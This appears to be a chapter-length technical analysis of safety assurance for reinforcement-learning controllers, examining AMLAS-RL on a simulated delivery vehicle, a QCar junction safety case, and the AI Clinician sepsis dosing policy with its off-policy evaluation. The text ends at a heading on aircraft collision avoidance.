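*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages that run alongside its development. If the team finds a problem at one stage, it may have to return to any earlier one. AMLAS-RL keeps the stages but changes what some of them involve.

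| Stage | What the team does in AMLAS | What AMLAS-RL changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Allocates system safety requirements to the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates them into terms that developers can build and test | Requirements apply to sequences of steps |
| 3. Data management | Sets requirements for the data and produces datasets | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the datasets |
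| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one by internal tests | The development log includes the reward function |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the chosen model on inputs absent from training | An independent team follows a plan that the developers have not seen |
| 6. Model deployment | Tests the model inside the complete system | The error log covers sequences of states |

Each stage ends with a piece of the safety argument, for which AMLAS supplies a template in Goal Structuring Notation. This notation is a standard way to diagram how a claim branches into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The top claim is that the component meets its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. The template also records an assumption that the wider safety process chose those requirements correctly. AMLAS does not test this assumption, so a team that starts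 from a lax limit can complete all six stages and still produce a dangerous machine.

The method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a component that recognises pedestrians for an emergency braking system. Although the system ran only in a simulator and had a deliberately small operating envelope, the project took about two years and produced 34 documents and other items of evidence, according to *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024).

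### Why the requirements cover sequences

AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a camera system that detects stop signs. The system must find the sign in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres of it, locate it to within 1.2 metres, and falsely report a sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames. A person can tell from any frame whether the detector was right.

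Nobody can do the same for a single pair of wheel speeds, because the right speeds depend on where the vehicle goes next and also determine what it will meet there. Imrie and colleagues therefore set requirements for the vehicle's behaviour over a whole mission.

One of those requirements limits the vehicle to 20 time steps in unsafe zones per mission. The same position and wheel speeds are therefore acceptable on the fifth such step but violate the requirement on the twenty-first. A list of safe state-action pairs could not express this limit unless the state included the number of steps already used.

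The policy drives the vehicle by itself, so its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. If it only steered and another controller handled the brakes, the team would have to work out how much of each requirement the steering could satisfy.

### What counts as good data in a simulator

Stage 3 changes most, because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting. Under AMLAS, the team checks whether data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For a stop-sign detector, they can do this by examining a fixed set of images. In AMLAS-RL, these properties become requirements for the simulator and for how the agent explores it.

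Relevance requires the simulated sensor readings to resemble those the deployed vehicle will receive. Accuracy requires the simulated vehicle to move as the real one would, so that a given pair of wheel speeds turns it by the same amount. Completeness requires the simulator to be able to produce the full range of conditions in the operating envelope.

Balance depends on exploration and is hard to maintain, because an agent that has learned to avoid obstacles collects less and less experience near them. The training plan has to counteract this by returning the agent to states near obstacles, for example by starting some runs there.

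### The vehicle and its limits

The vehicle has two independently driven wheels and must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The area also contains eight unsafe zones, which stand for anything that could gradually damage the goods, such as radiation. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one at every time step, so no mission can last longer than 250 steps. It has 16 range sensors for the goal, 16 for the unsafe zones and 16 for the obstacle. The policy converts these 48 readings into two wheel speeds.

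To find the hazards, Imrie and colleagues used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through a system's functions with guide words such as "too much", "less" and "too fast", and asks what each deviation could cause. Here the study found that a total of about 20 steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. The team also noted that a damaged vehicle endangers the people who go to retrieve it. It set three requirements:

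- **SR1:** The vehicle reaches its destination with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions.
- **SR2:** It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3:** It hits the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.

The published wording of SR3 is unclear, but a formula in the verification plan shows that 10 per cent is an upper limit. This limit is so generous that a fleet completing 200 missions a day could have 20 collisions, each doing substantial damage and creating a risky retrieval, and still comply. Hawkins and colleagues say that system safety requirements should state which risks are acceptable, and suggest deriving this from existing systems, standards or the views of people who know the setting. Imrie and colleagues attribute the 60 per cent to domain knowledge but do not derive the 10 per cent. These limits were invented for a demonstration, and meeting them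 would not show that a real vehicle was safe.

### Training

The developers used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits actions that vary continuously, such as wheel speeds. Like the drone's training algorithm, DDPG uses an actor and a critic, but its critic estimates action values, and the actor learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. The developers planned an initial 500 episodes in the simulator Safety-Gymnasium, with the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle placed at random each time.

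At each step, the vehicle earned a reward proportional to how much closer it had moved to the goal. It lost 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. (The published formula subtracts costs that are already negative, which would reward the vehicle for collisions. This must be a misprint, given how the text describes the penalties.)

The reward does not match the requirements very well. It penalizes one collision as much as 100 steps in unsafe zones, and it penalizes the twenty-first step no more than the first, although only the twenty-first breaks SR2. The policy couldn't respond to the limit anyway, because its 48 readings do not include the number of steps it has already spent in the zones.

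They also do not include the remaining energy. Training episodes could last 500 steps, twice what the energy supply allowed, to give the agent more chance to explore. A route of 400 steps therefore counted as a success in training but would fail in use. The reward had no separate penalty for slowness, so only the usual discounting of later rewards favored faster routes.

### The results

The developers ran 1,000 internal trials, and the results appeared to meet the requirements. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

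| | Required | Internal trials (1,000) | Random trials (500) | Near-obstacle trials (250) | Model built from 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Ran out of energy (calculated) | No separate limit | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |

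Each trial could end only in success, a collision or running out of energy, so the last row is what remains after subtracting the first two. Running out of energy was by far the most common failure, accounting for 169 of the 196 failed missions in the random trials. Successful missions in the internal trials finished with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took about 89 steps. Many of the vehicles that ran out therefore probably got stuck or wandered, rather than narrowly missing the deadline.

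During Stage 2, the team had told the developers that SR2 and SR3 might conflict with reaching the goal. It did not flag SR1, because reaching the goal was the purpose of training. But SR1 also contains the energy limit, which neither the policy's inputs nor its reward represented.

The internal collision rate of 7.56 per cent would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials, so either the rate or the number of trials must be wrong.

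### What the average hid

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the random trials and the model met all three requirements, but that the near-obstacle trials failed SR1 and SR2. They advised returning to Stage 3 to reconsider the plans for training and testing.

Random trials were unlikely to expose this weakness. In an area three metres square, only about 1.7 per cent of random starting positions, or about nine in 500 trials, would be 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Even if the vehicle had failed in all nine, its overall success rate would have fallen by less than two percentage points. Training used the same random placement, so the policy was also rarely trained from these positions.

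The evidence for a weakness near the obstacle is uneven. The success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than in the random trials, and the collision rate was 2.2 points higher. With this many trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 40 per cent of the time for success rates and about 25 per cent of the time for collision rates. The increase in average unsafe time, from 15.51 steps to 23.48, looks more serious, but how serious depends on how much missions varied, and Imrie and colleagues give only the averages. If the standard deviation was 40 steps, chance would produce such a gap about 1 per cent of the time. If it was 60 steps, the figure would be about 8 per cent. They also do not explain why starting near the obstacle should lead to more time in the zones, which are separate from it.

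The average is nevertheless enough to show that the vehicle violated SR2, which allows no mission to exceed 20 steps. Since no mission can last more than 250 steps, an average of 23.48 over 250 missions means that at least four exceeded 20. These missions were within the vehicle's operating envelope, because it may start in any unoccupied position, so the vehicle fails SR2 for the envelope as a whole.

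SR1 is harder to judge because it is unclear whether the 60 per cent applies to all missions together or to each kind of mission. If it applies to all missions together, the vehicle could still meet it with a rate of 57.6 per cent from difficult starting positions. If it applies to each kind, the team needs a list of kinds and enough trials of each. The team should choose between these readings in Stage 2, before anyone has seen the results.

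Finding the weakness also makes the hidden verification plan less useful, because once the developers know about the near-obstacle trials, they can train specifically for them. The verification team should repeat those trials after retraining, but it also needs new ones that the developers do not know about. For example, the vehicle might start far from the goal, where it is more likely to run out of energy, or have to pass between two unsafe zones.

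### Whether the random trials met the requirements

The random trials do not show that the vehicle meets SR1. It reached the goal in 304 of 500 missions, and the exact 95 per cent interval for its true success rate runs from about 56 to 65 per cent. A vehicle with a true rate of 58 per cent, below the required 60 per cent, would do at least this well in about one in nine such tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was above 60 per cent, the vehicle would have needed 319 successes in 500 missions, or about 64 per cent. At the observed rate of 60.8 per cent, the team would have needed about 10,000 trials to show this. Verifying a policy that barely passes takes many trials, and improving the policy may take less work than continuing to test it.

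The evidence for SR3 is much stronger. There were 27 collisions in 500 missions, which gives an interval of 3.6 to 7.8 per cent, entirely below the limit. The interval for the near-obstacle trials is 4.6 to 11.6 per cent, so the collision rate in those trials could still exceed the limit.

An average of 15.51 steps is the wrong measure for SR2, which limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones. The same average could come from 500 missions that each spent 15 or 16 steps there, all within the limit, or from as many as 369 missions that spent 21 steps and 131 that spent almost none. The team recorded unsafe time for each trial, so it could have tested SR2 directly by counting the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

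### A Markov model of the vehicle

The verification team also used model checking, in which software calculates whether a mathematical model satisfies a stated property. The model was a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A Markov decision process becomes such a chain once its policy is fixed. Each state had four parts: the vehicle's status (travelling, in an unsafe zone, collided or arrived), its remaining energy, its distance from the obstacle and its distance from an unsafe zone. The team estimated the transition probabilities from 5,000 trials and checked the chain with the program PRISM.

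PRISM's calculations are exact for the chain, but the chain describes the vehicle only roughly. It leaves out the distance to the goal. It also leaves out heading and speed, so a vehicle driving straight at the obstacle is in the same state as one driving away from it at the same distance. The transition probabilities are estimates, and some are probably based on very little data. If the team had divided each distance into ten bands, a moving vehicle would have about 25,000 possible states. The 5,000 trials would supply roughly 700,000 steps, an average of 28 per state, with far fewer in unusual states such as being close to the obstacle late in a mission.

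These defects may not have affected the three published results, but only because model checking added little to those results. If the team set each probability to the proportion observed in the trials and started the chain from the observed starting states, the chain would reproduce the averages of those trials. For example, suppose the vehicle spends a total of 120 steps close to the obstacle over 100 missions and collides in six of the missions. The chain then gives each of those steps a 5 per cent chance of collision and predicts 1.2 such steps per mission. Multiplying the two gives a collision rate of 6 per cent, which the team could have found by counting collisions. The same reasoning applies to the success rate and the average unsafe time.

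If the team built the chain this way, the last column of the results amounts to a larger set of random trials, and its agreement with the 500 random trials doesn't validate the model. Even 5,000 trials are too few to show whether SR1 is met, because a success rate of 60.4 per cent gives an interval from 59.0 to 61.8 per cent.

A Markov chain is more useful for questions that the team cannot answer by taking averages, but its answers to these questions can be wrong if the chain leaves out relevant information. Suppose, as a simplified case, that half of all vehicles cross an unsafe zone in two steps and the other half get stuck there for 38 steps. A chain that does not distinguish between these groups gives every vehicle a one-in-twenty chance of leaving at each step. It correctly predicts an average stay of 20 steps, but it also predicts that 36 per cent of vehicles stay longer than that,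 when the true figure is 50 per cent. Using such a chain to check SR2 would understate the violations. Imrie and colleagues advise teams to assess whether a simplified model still captures the system's important features, but they report no such assessment for the delivery vehicle model.

The published formulas also contain an error. In the definition of the vehicle's status, m = 2 means that it has hit the obstacle and m = 3 that it has reached the goal, but the formulas for checking SR1 and SR3 swap these values. As printed, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions and reach its goal in at most 10 per cent. The reported results make sense only if the values are corrected, so the team probably checked the right properties and printed them incorrectly. But an assessor who entered the printed formulas into PRISM would be checking the wrong requirements. A safety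 case has to let other people trace each claim to its evidence, and they couldn't do that here without first correcting the formulas.

### A safety case written after the controller

In the vehicle example, the requirements came before the policy, whereas Sivakumar, at York University in Toronto (not the University of York), built a safety case for an existing policy. This policy controls a Quanser QCar, a small-scale model car for teaching and research, at a four-way junction without traffic lights in an indoor test area. Up to four cars cross at a time. The policy has no advance information about whether the other cars will drive cautiously or aggressively, and they travel at one of five speeds between 0.3 and 1.5 metres per second.

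Sivakumar carried out the hazard analysis and risk assessment required by the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, then applied only Stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS. Sivakumar left out data management, model learning and verification because the developers had already finished them. This is a fair reason not to repeat the training but a poor one for omitting verification, because an independent team can test a finished policy. Verification was the stage that revealed the delivery vehicle's failure.

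One of the QCar's requirements is that it avoid collisions with a success rate of at least 96 per cent. The evidence is the developers' previously published results, including four scenarios in which every car crossed safely. If each scenario was a single run, then at 95 per cent confidence four successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47 per cent. Showing 96 per cent at the same confidence would take 74 runs without a collision, drawn from the full range of speeds, routes and driving styles. The safety case also uses the same four scenarios both to show that the requirements are valid and to show that the finished car meets them, but a safe crossing gives little information about whether the requirements are the right ones.

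Several of the requirements describe what the car should do in a particular situation. For example, it must slow down if it observes that a collision is likely. Such a rule has two weaknesses, though it looks easier to check than a limit on a whole mission. First, it depends on what the car observes, so a car whose laser scanner misses another vehicle could hit that vehicle without breaking the rule. Second, whether slowing down is safe depends on what happens over the next few seconds, since a car that brakes halfway across the junction may stop in another car's path.

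### Moving to physical robots

Imrie and colleagues state that Safety-Gymnasium can capture the delivery vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This is true only because the vehicle doesn't exist outside the simulator. The example therefore doesn't test the demands for accuracy and relevance, which matter most when a policy moves from a simulator to a real machine.

In June 2025, a month before AMLAS-RL was published, members of the same team published an account of their work with a physical robot. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes an industrial robot arm trained by reinforcement learning to handle objects in a mock-up of a glovebox, the sealed chamber in which nuclear workers handle radioactive material. The setup included 3D-printed "fuel pellets" and a transparent wall that could interfere with the cameras. The team trained the arm in the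 robotics simulator Gazebo and used the project to work out how to adapt AMLAS. They found that the safety case would need evidence about the simulator, including how accurate its physics was and how closely the simulated scene matched the real one. The account gives no failure rates for the arm.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) propose a separate framework called SAFE-RL and demonstrate it on three applications in small drones.

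Imrie and colleagues planned to repeat the AMLAS-RL delivery task with a physical robot, such as the wheeled Husky, after training it in Gazebo. No results from that robot, or from any other later use of AMLAS-RL, were known as of October 2026.

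## A sepsis treatment policy learned from patient records

A treatment policy cannot learn by trial and error on patients as the delivery vehicle could in its simulator, so developers train it offline, from records of treatments that doctors have already given. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained this way, the AI Clinician, which recommends drug doses for adults with sepsis in intensive care.

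Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and support circulation with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, but excess fluid can build up and damage organs, and excess vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. The AI Clinician recommends doses only for fluids and vasopressors.

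### From hospital records to patient states

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Komorowski and colleagues took 17,083 admissions with sepsis and built the model from a random 80 per cent of them. For each admission they extracted 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, blood pressure and laboratory results, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They divided this period into four-hour steps and averaged or summed the measurements in each.

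A clustering algorithm then grouped the four-hour summaries by similarity of measurements into 750 clusters. Each cluster is one state in a Markov decision process, and two further states represent death and discharge. The team recognised that the data capture a patient's condition only partly, and used this simpler model as an approximation.

Each treatment has five levels. The first is no drug, and the other four each cover a quarter of the non-zero doses that doctors gave.

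| Level | Highest vasopressor dose in four hours (µg per kg of body weight per minute) | Total fluid in four hours (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | Above 0.45 | Above 530 |

There are 25 possible actions. The reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with no intermediate rewards, and the discount factor is 0.99. The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting what followed each action in each state. It then used policy iteration, which repeatedly calculates the value of the current policy and switches each state to its highest-valued action until the policy stops changing.

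The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second database, patients received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, but would have received them 30 per cent of the time under the policy.

### What the records leave uncertain

The policy recommends the same doses for every patient in a state, even if they need different ones. Suppose half the patients in a state have weak hearts that cope badly with extra fluid. With a large dose of fluid, 92 per cent of patients with strong hearts survive, but only 68 per cent of those with weak hearts do. With a small dose, 80 per cent of patients with strong hearts and 76 per cent of those with weak hearts survive. Doctors can tell the patients apart, so they give the large dose to patients with strong hearts and the small dose to those with weak hearts. In the records, survival is therefore 92 per cent after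 the large dose and 76 per cent after the small one. A policy trained on these records recommends the large dose for everyone, and survival among patients with weak hearts falls from 76 to 68 per cent.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) calls such a variable a confounder because it affects both the doctor's decision and the outcome. The paper warns that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every confounder. Even if a variable is recorded, the state can fail to capture it when the clustering algorithm puts patients with different values in the same group.

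In their experiments on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, the recommendations also depended heavily on how patients were grouped. They sorted patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starts for the clustering algorithm. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14 per cent. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because several doses may work equally well, but the policies do not show when they do.

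A long time step can also hide important differences. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out that vasopressors act almost instantly, so a patient's blood pressure may collapse, and recover after a dose, within a single four-hour step. The summary of that step can then show a normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, which could teach the policy to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replies that four hours was coarse, but was an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model rapid changes.

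Even if all the patients in a state were alike, the records would contain few examples of many doses. The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 state-action pairs. The training records contained roughly 197,000 steps, an average of about ten per pair, but some pairs had far fewer because doctors avoid certain doses.

To limit this problem, Komorowski and colleagues restricted the policy to actions that doctors had taken relatively often and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. But if only five patients received a dose and all survived, the true death rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

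The learning algorithm adds to the problem by picking the action with the highest estimated value, which may be highest only because the patients who received that action were lucky. Suppose a state has ten permitted doses, all with a true survival rate of 80 per cent, and five patients received each one. There is a 98 per cent chance that all five patients survived on at least one dose. Ignoring discounting, the algorithm would value that dose at 100, although its true value is 60, the same as the others.

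Gottesman and colleagues saw a related error in their policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data had no records of similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors rarely or never chose for such patients, might be better.

In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors had chosen the AI Clinician's recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 where they chose it 5 per cent of the time or less. In those 237 states, doctors may have avoided the recommended action for good reasons that are not in the records. Collecting more records of ordinary care would not necessarily help, because doctors would probably keep avoiding the same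 doses.

### Estimating results without treating anyone

Before a hospital uses a policy, someone has to estimate how patients would fare under it. Off-policy evaluation does this from records of other people's decisions. Many of its methods use importance weighting, which gives more weight to records in which doctors acted as the new policy would have. The weight of a record is

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

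Here π is the new policy, β is the doctors' policy, and the product runs over every step in the record. Each factor is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that doctors would.

If the new policy always picks one action in each state, a patient record gets zero weight when the doctor's action differs from the policy's at any step. Suppose doctors choose the policy's dose 30 per cent of the time at each step. Over five steps, 0.3⁵ of the records, or 0.243 per cent, would match throughout. That is about 24 records in 10,000, each with a weight of about 412. If five of those 24 patients died, the estimated death rate would be 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 42 per cent. Over 13 steps, only about one record in six million would match.

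The probabilities of the doctors' choices are also estimates. If doctors actually chose the dose for these patients 20 per cent of the time, rather than the estimated 30 per cent, each weight would be too small by a factor of 7.6 after five steps.

A plain average of the weighted outcomes is unbiased but varies enormously. Gottesman and colleagues obtained estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which keeps the estimate in range but introduces a bias.

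Gottesman and colleagues, whose team included three developers of the AI Clinician, also counted how many patients contributed to such an estimate. They learned a sepsis policy with 750 states and tested it on the records of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the policy's doses throughout. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

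Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to existing practice, or that offer several options in each state, because more of the records can then be used in the evaluation. The more a policy differs from what doctors already do, the less evidence the records provide about it, which limits what off-policy evaluation can reveal.

### The estimated benefit

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different clusterings of the data and chose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. They estimated that value with weighted importance sampling, using a softened policy that took the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and other actions 1 per cent. Softening stopped a single mismatch from reducing a record's weight to zero, but it had little effect on which records determined the estimate. In the five-step example, records that matched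 the policy at every step would still carry about 95 per cent of the total weight on average.

The team then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. This test mattered because the best of 500 candidates may have ranked first by luck. The median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician.

The second figure is hard to believe. With rewards of 100 and −100, a value of 84.5 requires a death rate below 8 per cent, but 16.4 per cent of these patients died in hospital. Adjusting two treatments would therefore have to halve the number of deaths. According to the same paper, attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed.

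The estimated advantage also depended on how patients were grouped. When the team kept the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings, the AI Clinician's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66 per cent of them.

Jeter and colleagues noticed another warning sign. In most of the 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that other sepsis studies found the same. Komorowski and colleagues explain in their reply that only patients who received neither drug match this policy, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician does not benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. If the bias were strong, they say, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment.

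This reply shows that the AI Clinician is not simply a no-treatment policy, but it leaves open whether the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations are typical of the rest. Gottesman and colleagues studied a similar policy using the same database and found that matching patients had short stays, which suggests that the AI Clinician's matching patients may not be typical either.

As more direct evidence, Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same pattern for a policy that picked doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses that doctors give, so the gap between actual and recommended doses mainly measures how much treatment a patient received. Sicker patients receive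 larger doses and die more often. The 2018 analysis also averaged the gap over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre of fluid more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge in their reply.

When Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the transition probabilities were accurate, the developers reported a simulation of 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. But as with the Markov chain for the delivery vehicle, a model built from records should reproduce their averages. The agreement gives no information about what would happen to patients who received different doses.

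The two teams also disagree about the reward. Jeter and colleagues want a policy to earn some reward for maintaining normal blood pressure, because that is the immediate purpose of the drugs. Komorowski and colleagues answer that treatments can improve such measurements and still reduce survival, and that trials of different blood pressure targets found no difference in mortality. Rewarding only survival avoids this problem, but about 14 decisions then share a single outcome, which makes it harder to tell which doses helped.

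### Sudden changes in dose

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, considered the hazard of a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, rather than the usual concern that a recommended dose may be too high or too low. They worked with another published sepsis policy, which used a deep neural network. They mapped how doctors would use it on the ward, looked for hazards in that workflow, and then derived safety requirements for the policy from those hazards.

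A policy can cause sudden changes in dose even if each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. A small shift in the patient's measurements may move the recommendation from no vasopressor to a high dose. If the policy's inputs do not include the previous dose, it cannot distinguish a gradual increase from a sudden one, just as the delivery vehicle could not determine how many steps it had already spent in unsafe zones.

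Jia and colleagues changed the design of the learning system to meet the requirements, evaluated the result and presented the evidence in a safety case. One type of barrier they describe alters the inputs so that the policy takes account of safety-relevant information. Their detailed evidence covers only this hazard. Smaller changes in dose do not guarantee the right dose, and a limit on changes must still allow a rapid increase for a patient whose blood pressure collapses.

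As another safeguard, the doctor decides on a dose before seeing the policy's recommendation, then makes a final choice. Researchers can compare the two decisions to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Before a clinical trial, Jia and colleagues would also allow the policy to run in "silent mode", in which staff do not use its output.

### Four dangerous decisions

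Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Experts do not agree on the correct doses for sepsis, so they used clinical opinion and published research to define four clearly undesirable decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them in the MIMIC-III records. In the table, blood pressure refers to mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

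| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | How often doctors made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B. Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C. Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low (at most 55 and 5) | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
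| D. Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician recommended fewer unsafe decisions than doctors had made in scenarios A, B and D, over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, which it set by trial and error.

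| | Unsafe decisions among 984,269 decision points | Change from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | −6.6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | −11.9% |

These results partly address a concern raised by Jeter and colleagues, who tried to re-create the AI Clinician with one-hour steps and the records of 5,366 patients, all of whom received both drugs. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and a single selected case. Scenario A tests the original policy for the same error across many patients, and the policy made it less often than doctors did.

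However, the reported significance levels are unreliable. The statistical test treats every decision point as independent, but if the points came from the original 17,083 admissions, there were about 58 per admission, and the same patient's condition affects many of them. The test also treats the doctors' and the policy's decisions as if they concerned separate groups, though both concern the same patients.

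Some of the doctors' decisions that count as unsafe may have been correct. In scenario A, doctors were more likely to withhold treatment from patients who were less ill, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Other patients may have been near the end of life. The team did not examine whether patients did worse after the decisions it called unsafe, so part of the policy's advantage may come from treating people whom doctors were right not to treat.

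The study also takes each patient's condition from the records and tests what the policy would recommend at that point. If the policy had chosen the doses from the start, patients would have reached different conditions, perhaps including some in which its recommendations were worse. The four scenarios concern only the size of a dose, so they do not cover the sudden changes that Jia and colleagues studied.

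The retrained policy recommended almost 19,000 unsafe decisions despite the penalty, and the grouping of patients into states may be part of the reason. If the policy gives one recommendation per state, it cannot treat a patient with a blood pressure of 54 differently from one in the same state with a pressure of 60. A separate rule that checked each recommendation against the patient's own measurements could block all four decisions if the measurements were correct.

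Festor and colleagues conclude that the retraining improved safety without a substantial loss of performance. Their off-policy estimate of the policy's value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for doctors. If the team kept the original rewards for survival and death, a value of 0 would mean half the doctors' patients died, but about a fifth died in the original data. A value of 99.5 would mean at most one patient in 400 would die under the AI Clinician. These estimates are too far from reality to show that the retraining preserved performance.

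### Tests with clinicians

Later research has examined how doctors respond to such recommendations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 24 patient scenarios. Researchers chose some scenarios in which the AI Clinician's doses of both drugs were similar to the original doctors' doses, and others in which only one was. Veeva's registry entry *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU* describes a simulation that measures how much doctors change their doses after seeing suggestions from a hypothetical AI. Such experiments can show whether doctors would follow a policy, but they can't establish that it would benefit patients.

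Doctors may also be unable to judge the advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which studied clinicians' acceptance of recommendations based on the AI Clinician, describes the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient as largely unknowable. A patient may die after the right dose or survive the wrong one, so a doctor could follow the policy for months without learning whether it was helping. Asking doctors to approve each dose can stop obvious errors, such as the four that Festor and colleagues defined, but is a weak defence against doses that are slightly wrong for many patients.

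Another group developed a different system to advise on treating patients on ventilators who have sepsis and acute lung failure. The group's paper, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, proposes a "Clinician Turing Test", in which clinicians try to distinguish the system's recommendations from real doctors' decisions. This could expose bizarre advice before any patient receives it. But passing the test shows only that a policy resembles current practice, and the AI Clinician's claimed benefit depends on improving on that practice.

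In May 2026, the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concluded that most of the evidence on AI for sepsis care was still retrospective. It considered decision support appropriate at this stage but called for stronger evidence before any autonomous use. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues had described their AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses for patients.

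A fairly small randomised trial could test the 2018 estimate that the policy would reduce hospital mortality from 16.4 to below 8 per cent. With about 450 patients, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction that large. It would need about 10,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a fall of two percentage points.

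## An aircraft collision-avoidance policy checked by proof

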